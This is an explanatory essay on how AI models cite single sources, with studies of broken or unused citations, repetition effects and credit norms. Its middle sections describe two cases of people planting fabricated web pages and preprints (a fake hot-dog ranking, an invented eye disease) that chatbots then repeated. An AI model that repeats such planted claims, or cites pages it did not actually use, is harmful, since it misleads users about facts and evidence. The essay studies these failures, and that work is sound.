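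The two problems have different remedies. About two-thirds of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write a long report, had once led to real pages, so a fresher search index would help. Most of the failed addresses from Google's agent had no archived copy, so it needed to rely more on the addresses it had retrieved.

Most broken addresses disappeared when Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. It also tests only whether a page opens, so the page may still contain nothing about the footbridge.

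### When the model cites a page it didn't use

A model with the right page in its input may still answer from memory and cite the page. The reader usually can't tell, because the model's memory normally matches the page.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, deliberately made the retrieved pages disagree with the model's memory. If a model read the newsletter and answered "1911" for the footbridge, researchers using their method would change 1911 to 1937 everywhere in the retrieved pages, including the titles, and ask again. A model that then answers "1937" used the page, while one that still answers "1911" took the year from its weights.

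The researchers tested six open models on 800 questions each. Among the answers they could classify, 1.2 to 15.7% came from memory, depending on the model. Larger Qwen2.5 models tended to answer from memory more often, probably because they store more facts, but Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for 89 to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as for claims taken from the pages. Those citations were wrong as well as misleading, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from every page.

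The rates depend on how the researchers changed the pages. Qwen2.5-7B kept its remembered answer 4.6% of the time when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model might therefore use a page if its date is plausible but fall back on memory if the date is absurd. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more helpful answer that included the page's date, the date from memory and a warning that the source looked wrong.

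Automatic checkers, which are language models that judge whether a passage supports a statement, did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had taken from memory. In this experiment, a good checker should have noticed that the cited page gave a different date. But in ordinary use, even a perfect checker would miss some of these claims, because the cited page can support a statement that the model took from memory.

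Abbas and colleagues got better results by comparing the probability of the answer with and without the pages. But this comparison mostly measured whether the model could answer from memory, and a model that can do so may still take the answer from the page. When they used the comparison to flag suspicious citations, more than half of the flags were wrong.

Sole-source facts should suffer less from this problem than famous ones, because a model with little or no memory of the footbridge's date has nothing to substitute for what it reads. When Qwen2.5-7B could give the answer without any pages, 13.2% of its answers came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't.

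### If the newsletter is online, offline or deleted

Whether it is better to name the source from memory or look it up depends on what has happened to the newsletter since the developer collected it. Here, the newsletter is "offline" if the society has closed its website but a library keeps the printed issue, and "deleted" if it existed only as a web page that the society has removed.

| Newsletter | Naming the source from memory | Searching for the source |
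|---|---|---|
| Online | The model might name the newsletter, but the user still has to find the page | The model can read the page, or a repost, and link to it |
| Offline | The model might name the newsletter, which the user could request from the library | The model finds no page with the date, though it might find the library's catalogue |
| Deleted | The model might name a source that the user can't check | The model finds the page only if a web archive kept a copy |

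When the newsletter is online, searching is clearly better. It gives the user a page to read, and it works even if the model never stored the date. But the search still has to find the page, and pages on a small website are harder to find than pages on a famous one.

Huang and colleagues measured how much search quality matters, using RepliQA and a model trained with active indexing. With a good search method, the model answered 38.6% of questions correctly with the retrieved documents but not from memory, and 8.3% from memory but not with the documents. When they took four-fifths of the documents from a weaker search method, the first figure fell to 9.9% and the second rose to 22.0%. Systems that combined memory and retrieval generally did best. However, this model had practised extensively on those documents, so its memory of them was far better than a frontier model's memory of a newsletter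 is likely to be.

When the newsletter isn't online, a citation from memory could be useful even if it is incomplete. A librarian could start from "I think this comes from a local history society's newsletter." The model should leave out the issue number unless it has reason to trust it.

If the newsletter has been deleted, the Wayback Machine is the best place to look for it, but archives are less likely to have copied a small society's page than a newspaper's. Under Rao and colleagues' rule, a real newsletter that nobody archived would count as an invented source. So when a check fails, the user can't verify the citation, but the model may not have made it up.

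If a search fails in any of these cases, the model should keep what it remembers separate from what it found. It could reply, "I remember the date as 14 May 1911, possibly from a local history newsletter, but I found no page that gives it." It shouldn't link to a general history of the railway just to have something to cite.

### The page that supports a claim and the page that taught it

A reader may take a citation to mean that the page supports the statement, or that the model got the statement from the page. Most tests of citation quality measure only the first. For checking a date, that is also what the reader needs. Any page that gives the footbridge's opening date will do, whether or not the model trained on it or used it to answer. (Whether that page deserves belief is a separate question.)

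An author who wants credit needs to know where the model got the date. Suppose the model learned it from the society's newsletter, and the parish council later published a page with the same date. If the model answers from memory and cites the council's page, the reader can check the date, but the society gets no credit. If the model looks up the date on the council's page, citing that page is accurate, though the society may have published the date first.

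When a fact has only one source, the two kinds of page are usually the same, because only the newsletter and its copies give the date. External citation can then serve both the reader and the author, as long as the citation credits the society when the page found is a repost.

An internal citation is weaker evidence than it looks for an author trying to show that a model learned a fact from their work. It names the document that the model associates with the fact, but the model may be guessing from the subject. In Huang and colleagues' tests, precision was 56% when the correct title closely resembled the question and answer, and 40% when many other titles resembled them more. The model had therefore learned real links between facts and documents, but it also relied on the titles' wording. To show that a model learned the date from its newsletter, the society would need stronger evidence,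 such as a comparison with models trained without the newsletter.

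## When the only source is wrong or invented

A model that recalls the newsletter's date perfectly will still be wrong if the newsletter printed the wrong date. A model that searches the web and finds only one page on a subject runs the same risk. In two well-documented cases, people published claims they had made up, and chatbots repeated them as fact.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. Landymore, in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, reports that Germain based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Germain put himself first, followed by some real colleagues, who had agreed to be included, and some invented ones.

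Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking to people who asked about the subject. Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, which seemed to help.

The chatbots found the claim through search. The page was one day old, so it could not have been in any chatbot's training data, because developers stop collecting training text months before they release a model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), for example, lists a December 2025 cutoff for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026.

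Germain's page also had almost no competition. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's figures for searches on the topic are a flat line. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article that ranked her first, but the AI tool she was trying to fool still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guesses that this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

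Neither Landymore nor Scientific American reports how many times Germain asked each chatbot, how often it gave the false answer, or why Claude did better. Claude may have treated the page as unreliable, or its search may not have found it. Later models may have trained on the page, but they probably also trained on the articles exposing it. By late February, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) had quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that called the page "deliberately fake".

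### The invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how web text ends up in a language model. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024 about "bixonimania", a made-up condition in which blue light from screens discolours the eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she was targeting Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training.

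The team left plenty of clues that bixonimania was invented. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The later preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, the range from green to red. But it also lists three other papers with bixonimania in their titles, so a reader who only glanced at the references would think several groups had studied the condition.

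In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini told users that too much blue light caused it. In Osmanovic Thunström's tests, a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

That November, the medical journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). Banchhor and colleagues called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They cited a reference for this and had not studied bixonimania themselves. The journal retracted their paper in March 2026. On 10 April the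 preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

The answers from April 2024 almost certainly relied on search, since the earliest blog post was only weeks old. Some of the wording may also have been confabulated, because a model asked directly about an unfamiliar disease can easily produce a vague sentence about how rare it is. Later answers could have come from search, training or both. Testing the same models with search turned off would help show which, but neither magazine reports doing this. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation in Cureus made the condition look more real to the models. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the models' answers before and after the citation appeared.

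### How far one source should move belief

Suppose the newsletter also claims that a government minister opened the Harrow Lane footbridge. Before reading it, someone who knows the district might put the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Suppose too that the society would print the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, perhaps because a family legend had misled the writer. The claim is then 18 times likelier to appear if it is true. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

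new odds = old odds × P(source makes the claim if true) / P(source makes the claim if false)

This is 1/4 × 18, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 82%.

Suppose ten websites repost the article without checking it. They would have done so whether or not a minister had come, so each repost multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 82%. Suppose instead that someone finds the diary of an engineer who attended the opening. If the diary is independent of the newsletter and equally reliable, the odds rise to 4.5 × 18, or 81 to 1, which is about 99%. A reader who mistook just two of the reposts for independent sources would calculate odds of 1,458 to 1 from a single newsletter.

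Many sources are partly independent. For numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives the number of independent sources that k dependent ones are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ten people estimate the length of the bridge and ρ is 0.5, their estimates are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more people never brings that number to 2.

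The figure of 18 is specific to this claim, and for an exact date in the same newsletter it would be much larger. Before anyone reads the newsletter, the chance of any particular day is about 1 in 73,000, but a writer who gets the date wrong is very unlikely to name that day by accident. If the society gets 90% of its dates right and its errors are scattered evenly, a reader can be 90% sure that 14 May 1911 is correct.

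Germain's article is the opposite case. People who want attention will rank themselves first whether or not they deserve it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the article should hardly change anyone's mind. Companies do the same with their products. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, used a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

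The absence of other sources can also be evidence against a claim. A real championship would have organisers, losing contestants and probably a local news report. If there were only a 10% chance of finding no other mention of a real contest, and a near certainty of finding none of an invented one, then finding none would divide the odds that the contest was real by ten, lowering a probability of 82% to 31%. But the opening of a small bridge in 1911 might well have left no other trace online. If there were a 90% chance of finding no other source even for a true claim, finding none would lower 82% only to about 80%.

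### Do models weigh quality or count texts?

Models prefer some sources to others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that described the same invented person, building or event but disagreed on one detail. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations, which would count against a history society's newsletter, but most models slightly preferred a newspaper from the place in question.

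Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with extra training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested repetition more directly. The researchers gave four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no other knowledge of these people, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as the false ones. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

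| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

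By the calculation above, three reprints should have the same effect as one report. The two smaller models instead treated them as strong confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no significant extra weight to identical copies, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which anyone can produce from one article in seconds.

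Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the note was a mistake, though it looks impressive. Three reports from one source provide the same evidence as one report, so once the model was told that the reports shared a source, its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. It fell to zero instead, and the model labeled 90% of the claims false. When "unsure" was an option, the model answered "unsure" every time, which is much easier to defend.

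These models are small or more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but recognising a copy remains hard. Metales and colleagues' software matched 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, but it found none of the 600 rewrites they had language models produce. Models also can't safely trust a text's stated source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that claimed origins change how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing authenticates them, so a writer can make a claim carry more weight by attributing it to a better source.

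Chatbots with web access did well in a more realistic test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to ask six chatbots 30 questions in July 2026 based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories. On average, they debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data.

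A sole-source claim needs that kind of judgement, but these were prominent stories that other people had already investigated. NPR also cites Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion and whose research found more errors where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The hot-dog championship is an extreme example, since at first there was no reliable source on it.

All these tests put the reports in the model's input. A model that learns a claim in training has even less information about where it came from, because each copy adds another exposure and the weights don't record how many original sources there were.

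### When sources disagree

A false claim does less harm if the model also knows the true one and mentions both. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested how often models do this from memory. They looked for documents that contradicted each other among web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. They kept 1,094 questions for which independent, authoritative sources also supported each answer. One question asks for Mother Teresa's reported date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

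Kimi K3, the best of the 32 models, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions. It gave one correct account and left out the other for 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. For 18.8% of the questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts.

Pan and colleagues then counted the documents supporting each account in a public collection, as a rough guide to what the models had seen in training. The more documents supported the less common account, the more likely models were to give both. The more documents supported the more common account, the less likely models were to fail completely, but the more likely they were to give only that account. These are correlations, and leaving out an account can be good judgement. For example, Mother Teresa was baptised on 27 August, which probably explains why some sources give that date as her birthday.

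The result is still worrying when the only source corrects a popular mistake. Suppose an old guidebook says the footbridge opened in 1908, and fifty websites have copied the date. The society then finds the original programme and prints the right date in its newsletter. A model trained on all these pages will probably answer 1908, and the user won't learn that anyone disagrees.

### Single sources in journalism, history and Wikipedia

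Journalists often want two sources before they publish a contested claim. Metales and colleagues note that the sources must be independent, so ten newspapers carrying the same agency story count as one. Newsrooms do publish from a single source when it is good enough, such as a court judgment or a named official describing their own decision.

When only one account of an event survives, historians ask how the writer could have known, how long after the event they wrote, and what they stood to gain. The only surviving eyewitness account of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 comes from two letters that Pliny the Younger wrote years later. Historians use it, but they allow for the delay and compare it with the volcanic deposits. They also look for shared mistakes. If two accounts of the footbridge misspell the engineer's name in the same way, one probably copied the other.

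Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, have long graded every person in the chain that passed a report down. A weak chain gains credit if an independent one supports it. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts this method for AI systems. In one of its tests, the separate chains came from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, whose editors often adapt articles from the main edition, so the paper treats that test as a check that the software works, not as a clean test of independence.

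Wikipedia accepts one reliable published source for most statements but requires several for surprising claims and for damaging allegations about public figures. Editors mostly avoid self-published pages, which would rule out Germain's article. The newsletter might support a sentence about the footbridge in an article on the railway, but the bridge would normally need substantial coverage in several independent sources to have its own article.

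Wikipedia also forbids editors from citing Wikipedia or sites that copy it. The rule is meant to prevent circular citation, in which a claim is supported by a source that took it from Wikipedia. In 2008 an American student added a made-up nickname for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia. Newspapers repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as evidence for the name.

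The bixonimania paper in Cureus could have started a similar loop. A chatbot could cite the journal, a doctor could repeat the chatbot's answer in a new article, and a later model could train on that article. Peer review doesn't reliably stop this, because reviewers rarely repeat the observations. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a journal that published a case report based on a 2015 April Fools' joke about a man whose heart was in his abdomen.

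A user who reads the date 14 May 1911 in the newsletter and asks a chatbot to confirm it may get the same date back. If the model learned the date from the newsletter, its answer adds no evidence.

### Why a model shouldn't always demand two sources

Many true claims first come from a single source, such as the only witness to an accident or the only laboratory to have measured something new. Models that repeated only what two independent sources had confirmed would leave out most new results and much of local history. In the minister example, the claim is 82% likely to be true after one report, which passes a 75% confidence threshold. Rejecting every claim with that probability would discard about 4.5 true claims for each false one.

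The rule makes more sense when an error would do serious harm and other sources would soon cover a true claim. An error about a new disease could do such harm, and if the disease is real, other sources should describe it within a few years. A wrong opening date for a bridge would do little harm, and other sources would not soon cover the date even if it were right.

A model can also examine the one source it has. Anyone who read the methods section of the bixonimania preprint would have found the made-up participants without needing a second paper. If the newsletter described crowds enjoying a Saturday afternoon at the opening, a calendar would expose the mistake, since 14 May 1911 was a Sunday. These checks catch careless errors and jokes much better than they catch a competent liar, who would leave out obvious giveaways such as the preprint's mention of Sideshow Bob.

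### When "according to" helps the reader

Attribution is useful when it helps the reader judge how far to trust a claim. For example, a model could write, "According to the local history society's newsletter, the only source I found, the footbridge opened on 14 May 1911." The reader can then judge how well a history society would know the date. (A model that hasn't searched would have to leave out "the only source I found".) "According to online sources" gives the reader nothing to judge or check, and the plural wrongly suggests that more than one source confirms the date.

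Naming a source can also mislead. "According to a 2026 ranking, Thomas Germain is the best hot-dog eater in tech journalism" is an accurate attribution, but it leaves out the most important fact, that Germain wrote the ranking himself. A better answer would be, "Germain ranks himself first in an article on his own website, and I found no other evidence that the contest took place." This has to be in the answer itself, because a link is easy to ignore. Landymore mentions a study in which people were 58% less likely to click a link when an AI summary appeared above it.

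Where a warning appears also matters. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. The chatbot said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, after the reader had already seen the false claim attributed to a respected magazine.

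If a model has good reason to think a claim is false, it should say so rather than just attribute the claim to its source. A worried patient with sore eyes who is told "According to a preprint, bixonimania is caused by blue light" has to discover the problem alone. A model that has read the preprint could tell the patient that bixonimania isn't a recognised condition and that the study's participants were made up, then suggest seeing a doctor if the soreness continues.

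## What is owed to a sole source

"14 May 1911" fully answers someone who asks when the Harrow Lane footbridge opened. Suppose one of the history society's volunteers spent several Saturdays in a record office finding that date. If a model states it without naming the source, the reader has no reason to visit the society's website, join the society or buy its booklet about the railway. A freelance reporter in the same position could lose income. A scientist could lose priority, the recognition for finding something first, which jobs and grants often depend on.

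When one newsletter is the only place to find a date, a reader who gets the date from a chatbot may not need to visit the newsletter at all. This hardly matters for a famous fact, such as the capital of France, because no publisher relies on being its only source.

### Facts are free to use

Copyright protects how an author expresses a fact, but anyone may repeat the fact itself. The leading American case is *Feist v. Rural*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural Telephone Service, a small Kansas company, published a directory of its customers. Feist Publications, which made directories covering larger areas, asked to license the listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Rural could prove the copying because Feist's directory included four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

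Rural still lost. The Court held that the first person to report a fact discovers it rather than creates it, and that hard work in collecting facts doesn't earn a copyright in them. Copyright can protect a compilation if its author selects or arranges the facts in an original way, but Rural had only listed its customers alphabetically.

The society would be in much the same position. Even if it could prove that a model learned the date from its newsletter, it would have no claim to the date under American copyright law, despite the Saturdays its volunteer spent in the record office.

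Copyright protects historical theories little more than it protects facts. In 1962 A. A. Hoehling published a book arguing that a crew member had sabotaged the airship Hindenburg, and Universal later released a film based on the same theory. A federal appeals court ruled for Universal in 1980 because Hoehling had presented the theory as an account of what actually happened. If the society had worked out the footbridge's date by combining a contractor's invoice with a railway timetable, other people could repeat its reasoning as well as its conclusion, as long as they used their own words.

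The law makes narrow exceptions for news. In 1918 the US Supreme Court stopped the International News Service from taking fresh war news from the Associated Press and selling it to rival newspapers. Some states still recognise this kind of claim, known as "hot news" misappropriation, but courts have limited it to time-sensitive information, which excludes a date from 1911, and to direct competitors whose free-riding threatens the business that gathered the news.

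In 2019, the European Union gave press publishers a right over the online use of their publications. It lasts two years and doesn't cover very short extracts or the facts reported. A separate European right, from 1996, covers databases that took a substantial investment to build. Stating one date from the society's table of local bridge openings wouldn't infringe it, but copying the whole table might, even if it were done systematically a few rows at a time.

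Different rules apply when someone copies the society's words. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets people quote published works but requires them to name the source, and the author too if the source gives a name. Repeating a paragraph from the newsletter in a model's output might therefore require a credit, while giving only the date would not. A contract or the law of confidence may also restrict the use of facts shared in confidence, even though copyright doesn't.

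Facts are free to use for a good reason. If the society owned the date, it could stop a rival historian from correcting it or charge the parish council for putting it on a plaque. So a model may state the date, and the remaining question is whether it should also say who found it.

### Why scholars and reporters expect more

Academic rules on credit cover much more than copyright does. The US government's definition of research misconduct includes taking another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without giving appropriate credit. A historian who restated the society's finding in new words without crediting the society would not infringe copyright, but colleagues could fairly call it plagiarism.

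In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described the underlying bargain, in which scientists give up control over their findings so that everyone can use them, and get recognition in return. Using a finding without crediting its source breaks that bargain, which is why researchers can be so bitter about a missing citation even when it cost them no money.

Scholars don't cite sources for common knowledge, such as the year the First World War began. A sole-source fact is about as far from common knowledge as a published fact can be, so under ordinary academic rules the case for citing it is one of the strongest.

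Journalists have a similar custom. In 2010 the Associated Press told its staff to credit other news organisations, including blogs, for stories they had broken, even when its own reporters had since confirmed the facts. The first reporter still found the story, even if others no longer have to rely on that reporter's account. Newsrooms don't always follow this custom, and local reporters often complain that national outlets take their stories without crediting them.

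It isn't obvious that a chatbot should follow the customs of either profession. A friend who knows when the footbridge opened can say so without being accused of plagiarism, but that friend is telling only one person. A widely used assistant may answer nearly everyone who ever asks about the bridge, and could easily reach more people with the date than the newsletter did. In that respect it is more like a reference book, and readers expect reference books to give their sources.

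### What each argument for credit asks for

The simplest argument for naming a sole source is fairness. The volunteer did the work, and the model can name the society in a few words. But fairness requires crediting the origin of the fact, which may not be the page the model used. If the volunteer took the date from an earlier historian's unpublished notes, that historian deserves a share of the credit, and a careful volunteer would have said so in the newsletter.

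Credit also lets readers check the date, whether or not the author cares about recognition. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released their published rules for models under a Creative Commons dedication that lets anyone use the text without permission or credit. Someone quoting those rules should still name them, because a reader may want to look up the passage.

The third argument is that if chatbots absorb a small society's work and its readers disappear, the volunteers may stop publishing their newsletter. The next date they find would then stay in a notebook, where people can't read it and models can't be trained on it. This argument may have the largest consequences, but it has the least evidence behind it. Credit alone might not be enough to prevent this, since people seldom click on links beneath an AI summary, but naming the society at least gives it some chance of gaining a member,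 where otherwise it would have none.

### Do the objections survive when there is one source?

Most answers draw on many texts, so a duty to credit every contributor would be impossible to meet. A model that explains how bridges carry weight has learned from textbooks, lecture notes and arguments on engineering forums, and no short list of names would be accurate. Even the footbridge answer relies on thousands of documents for its grammar and the idea of a bridge opening.

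The objection fails for the date itself, because only one document gives it and the credit doesn't have to be divided among thousands of contributors. Like human writers, a model can name the source of the date without naming the sources it learned English from.

The model usually can't tell how many training documents gave a date. But it can recognise the kind of fact that tends to have few sources, such as the exact date of an obscure local event, and treat that as a reason to search before answering.

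A reference after every clause can also make an answer tiresome to read and worse to listen to. An answer about one bridge needs only one short credit, such as "according to the local history society's newsletter." If someone asks for a table of sixty bridges, each sourced from a different newsletter, the credits could go in their own column. If a user wants only the date, to fit on a label, the model can leave the credit off the label and mention it alongside.

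The most serious objection is that a model may name the wrong source, and this risk is greater when a fact has only one source. A model is likely to misname an obscure newsletter because so few documents connect its name with the fact. A wrong credit can make a parish council answerable for a date it never published. It also harms the society more than naming no source would, since a reader who might have looked for a missing source probably won't look once the parish council is named.

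The threshold for deciding when to answer, c/(c + v), also applies to naming a source, where v is the value of a correct credit and c is the harm of a wrong one. If a wrong credit does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should name a source only when its chance of being right is above about 67%. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, even models trained to name sources from memory reached a citation precision of at most 39%. On these figures, a model should rarely name an obscure source from memory without another reason to trust the name, and should usually search first.

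A duty to name a source every time would therefore do harm, because models would invent names to meet it. A conditional duty avoids all three objections. A model should name the source of a specific, little-known fact if it has identified that source, and say so if it hasn't.

A model often can't identify its source because of choices its developer made, such as removing the society's name during cleaning, keeping a repost instead of the original, or training on text without web addresses. Some of those choices have good technical reasons, but a developer that discards the records is responsible for the ignorance it later gives as an excuse. It can partly make up for this by giving the model a search tool and training it to look for the original page.

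### The enzyme dispute

A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to settle credit without such records. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude model had "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from scientists. Biologists developed the CRISPR gene-editing tool from a bacterial defence system, which they first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

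About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of those 20 systems combines an enzyme known from earlier studies with a partner gene and a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, but nobody yet knows what it does.

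Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes since first coming across them in 2022. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes his remarks to the New York Times. The team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but hadn't published. It had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

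Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It added that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that Anthropic's molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre told CNN, as Recul reports, that "It is essentially the same finding", but he said he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that people and existing knowledge had guided the search to a greater extent than the word "autonomous" suggests. In a later interview with the news agency Anadolu, published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that Claude had access to some of his team's Google Drive files and Slack messages through extensions, and again that he couldn't say whether his unpublished research had led to the result. The Turkish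 newspaper nevertheless used the word "stolen" in its headline, so readers who saw only the headline would attribute to Mestre an accusation he had declined to make.

One of the two disputes here is about who noticed the repeats first. Mestre could support his claim with dated drafts and files, and his old conversations with Claude might also be evidence, since they would show what he knew and when. But scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, and Anthropic worded its reply accordingly, without denying that somebody might have known earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "Many of us know about these systems", so Mestre's team may not have been the only one.

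The other dispute is over whether anything from Mestre's team helped Claude find the system. A close match between the two findings is weak evidence that it did. A model could hardly get the footbridge's date right without the newsletter or a copy of it, but the repeats are in viral DNA that other biologists can examine. Two groups looking at the same genes in the same viruses could easily notice the same thing without a leak.

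Anthropic does have a record of the search. In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use transcripts of the agents' sessions to show that Claude found the system by reading the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. They also trace this recognition to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA in general. This is fair evidence that Claude could have spotted the pattern without having heard of jumbotrons. But the transcripts record only what the agents did during those 21 hours, not what the model had trained on months earlier or whether that training made one candidate look more interesting than another.

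The word "autonomous" also needs some qualification. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Mestre told Anadolu's reporter that the agents had received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already prepared. He said that even if Claude owed nothing to his team, he would call the work AI-assisted science.

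Better records could settle much of the provenance question. An outside auditor could search the training data for the team's drafts and the word "jumbotron", check the data settings on the team's accounts, and examine logs of which connected files Claude opened and what happened to their contents. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before the team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If that model picked out the same system, the conversations weren't necessary for finding it. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be worse at the task.

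None of these checks is public. Anthropic's denial may well be correct, and nothing published contradicts it, but outsiders have to take the company's word for what was in the training data. It hasn't been proven that the model learned the idea from one document, and it isn't even clear that the idea came from only one document or team.

Mestre has asked for such records and controls. He wants AI companies to publish clear rules on how long they keep data, ask for explicit consent, separate the data a model reads while working from the data used to train it, and let researchers audit which connected services an agent can reach. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he has also decided to stop using Claude. This is only one researcher's decision, but it is consistent with the argument about the next newsletter, that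 people may share less when they can't tell where their work will end up.

A model asked today who discovered the system could answer that Anthropic reported the repeats in September 2026, and that a Copenhagen team says it had noticed them more than a year earlier but hadn't published. Both statements are accurate however the dispute ends, so the model doesn't have to take a side.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

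The main published guides to how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models should behave are *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) and the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025). *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values that Anthropic trains Claude to have. The *Model Spec* is more like a rule book, with levels of authority that determine whose instructions prevail. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described.

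OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the changes of 18 August 2026, which include clearer guidance on questions with false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both could affect answers about the footbridge. A user might wrongly assume that the bridge opened in 1908 and ask why, or might ask where the model learned the date, which it cannot determine.

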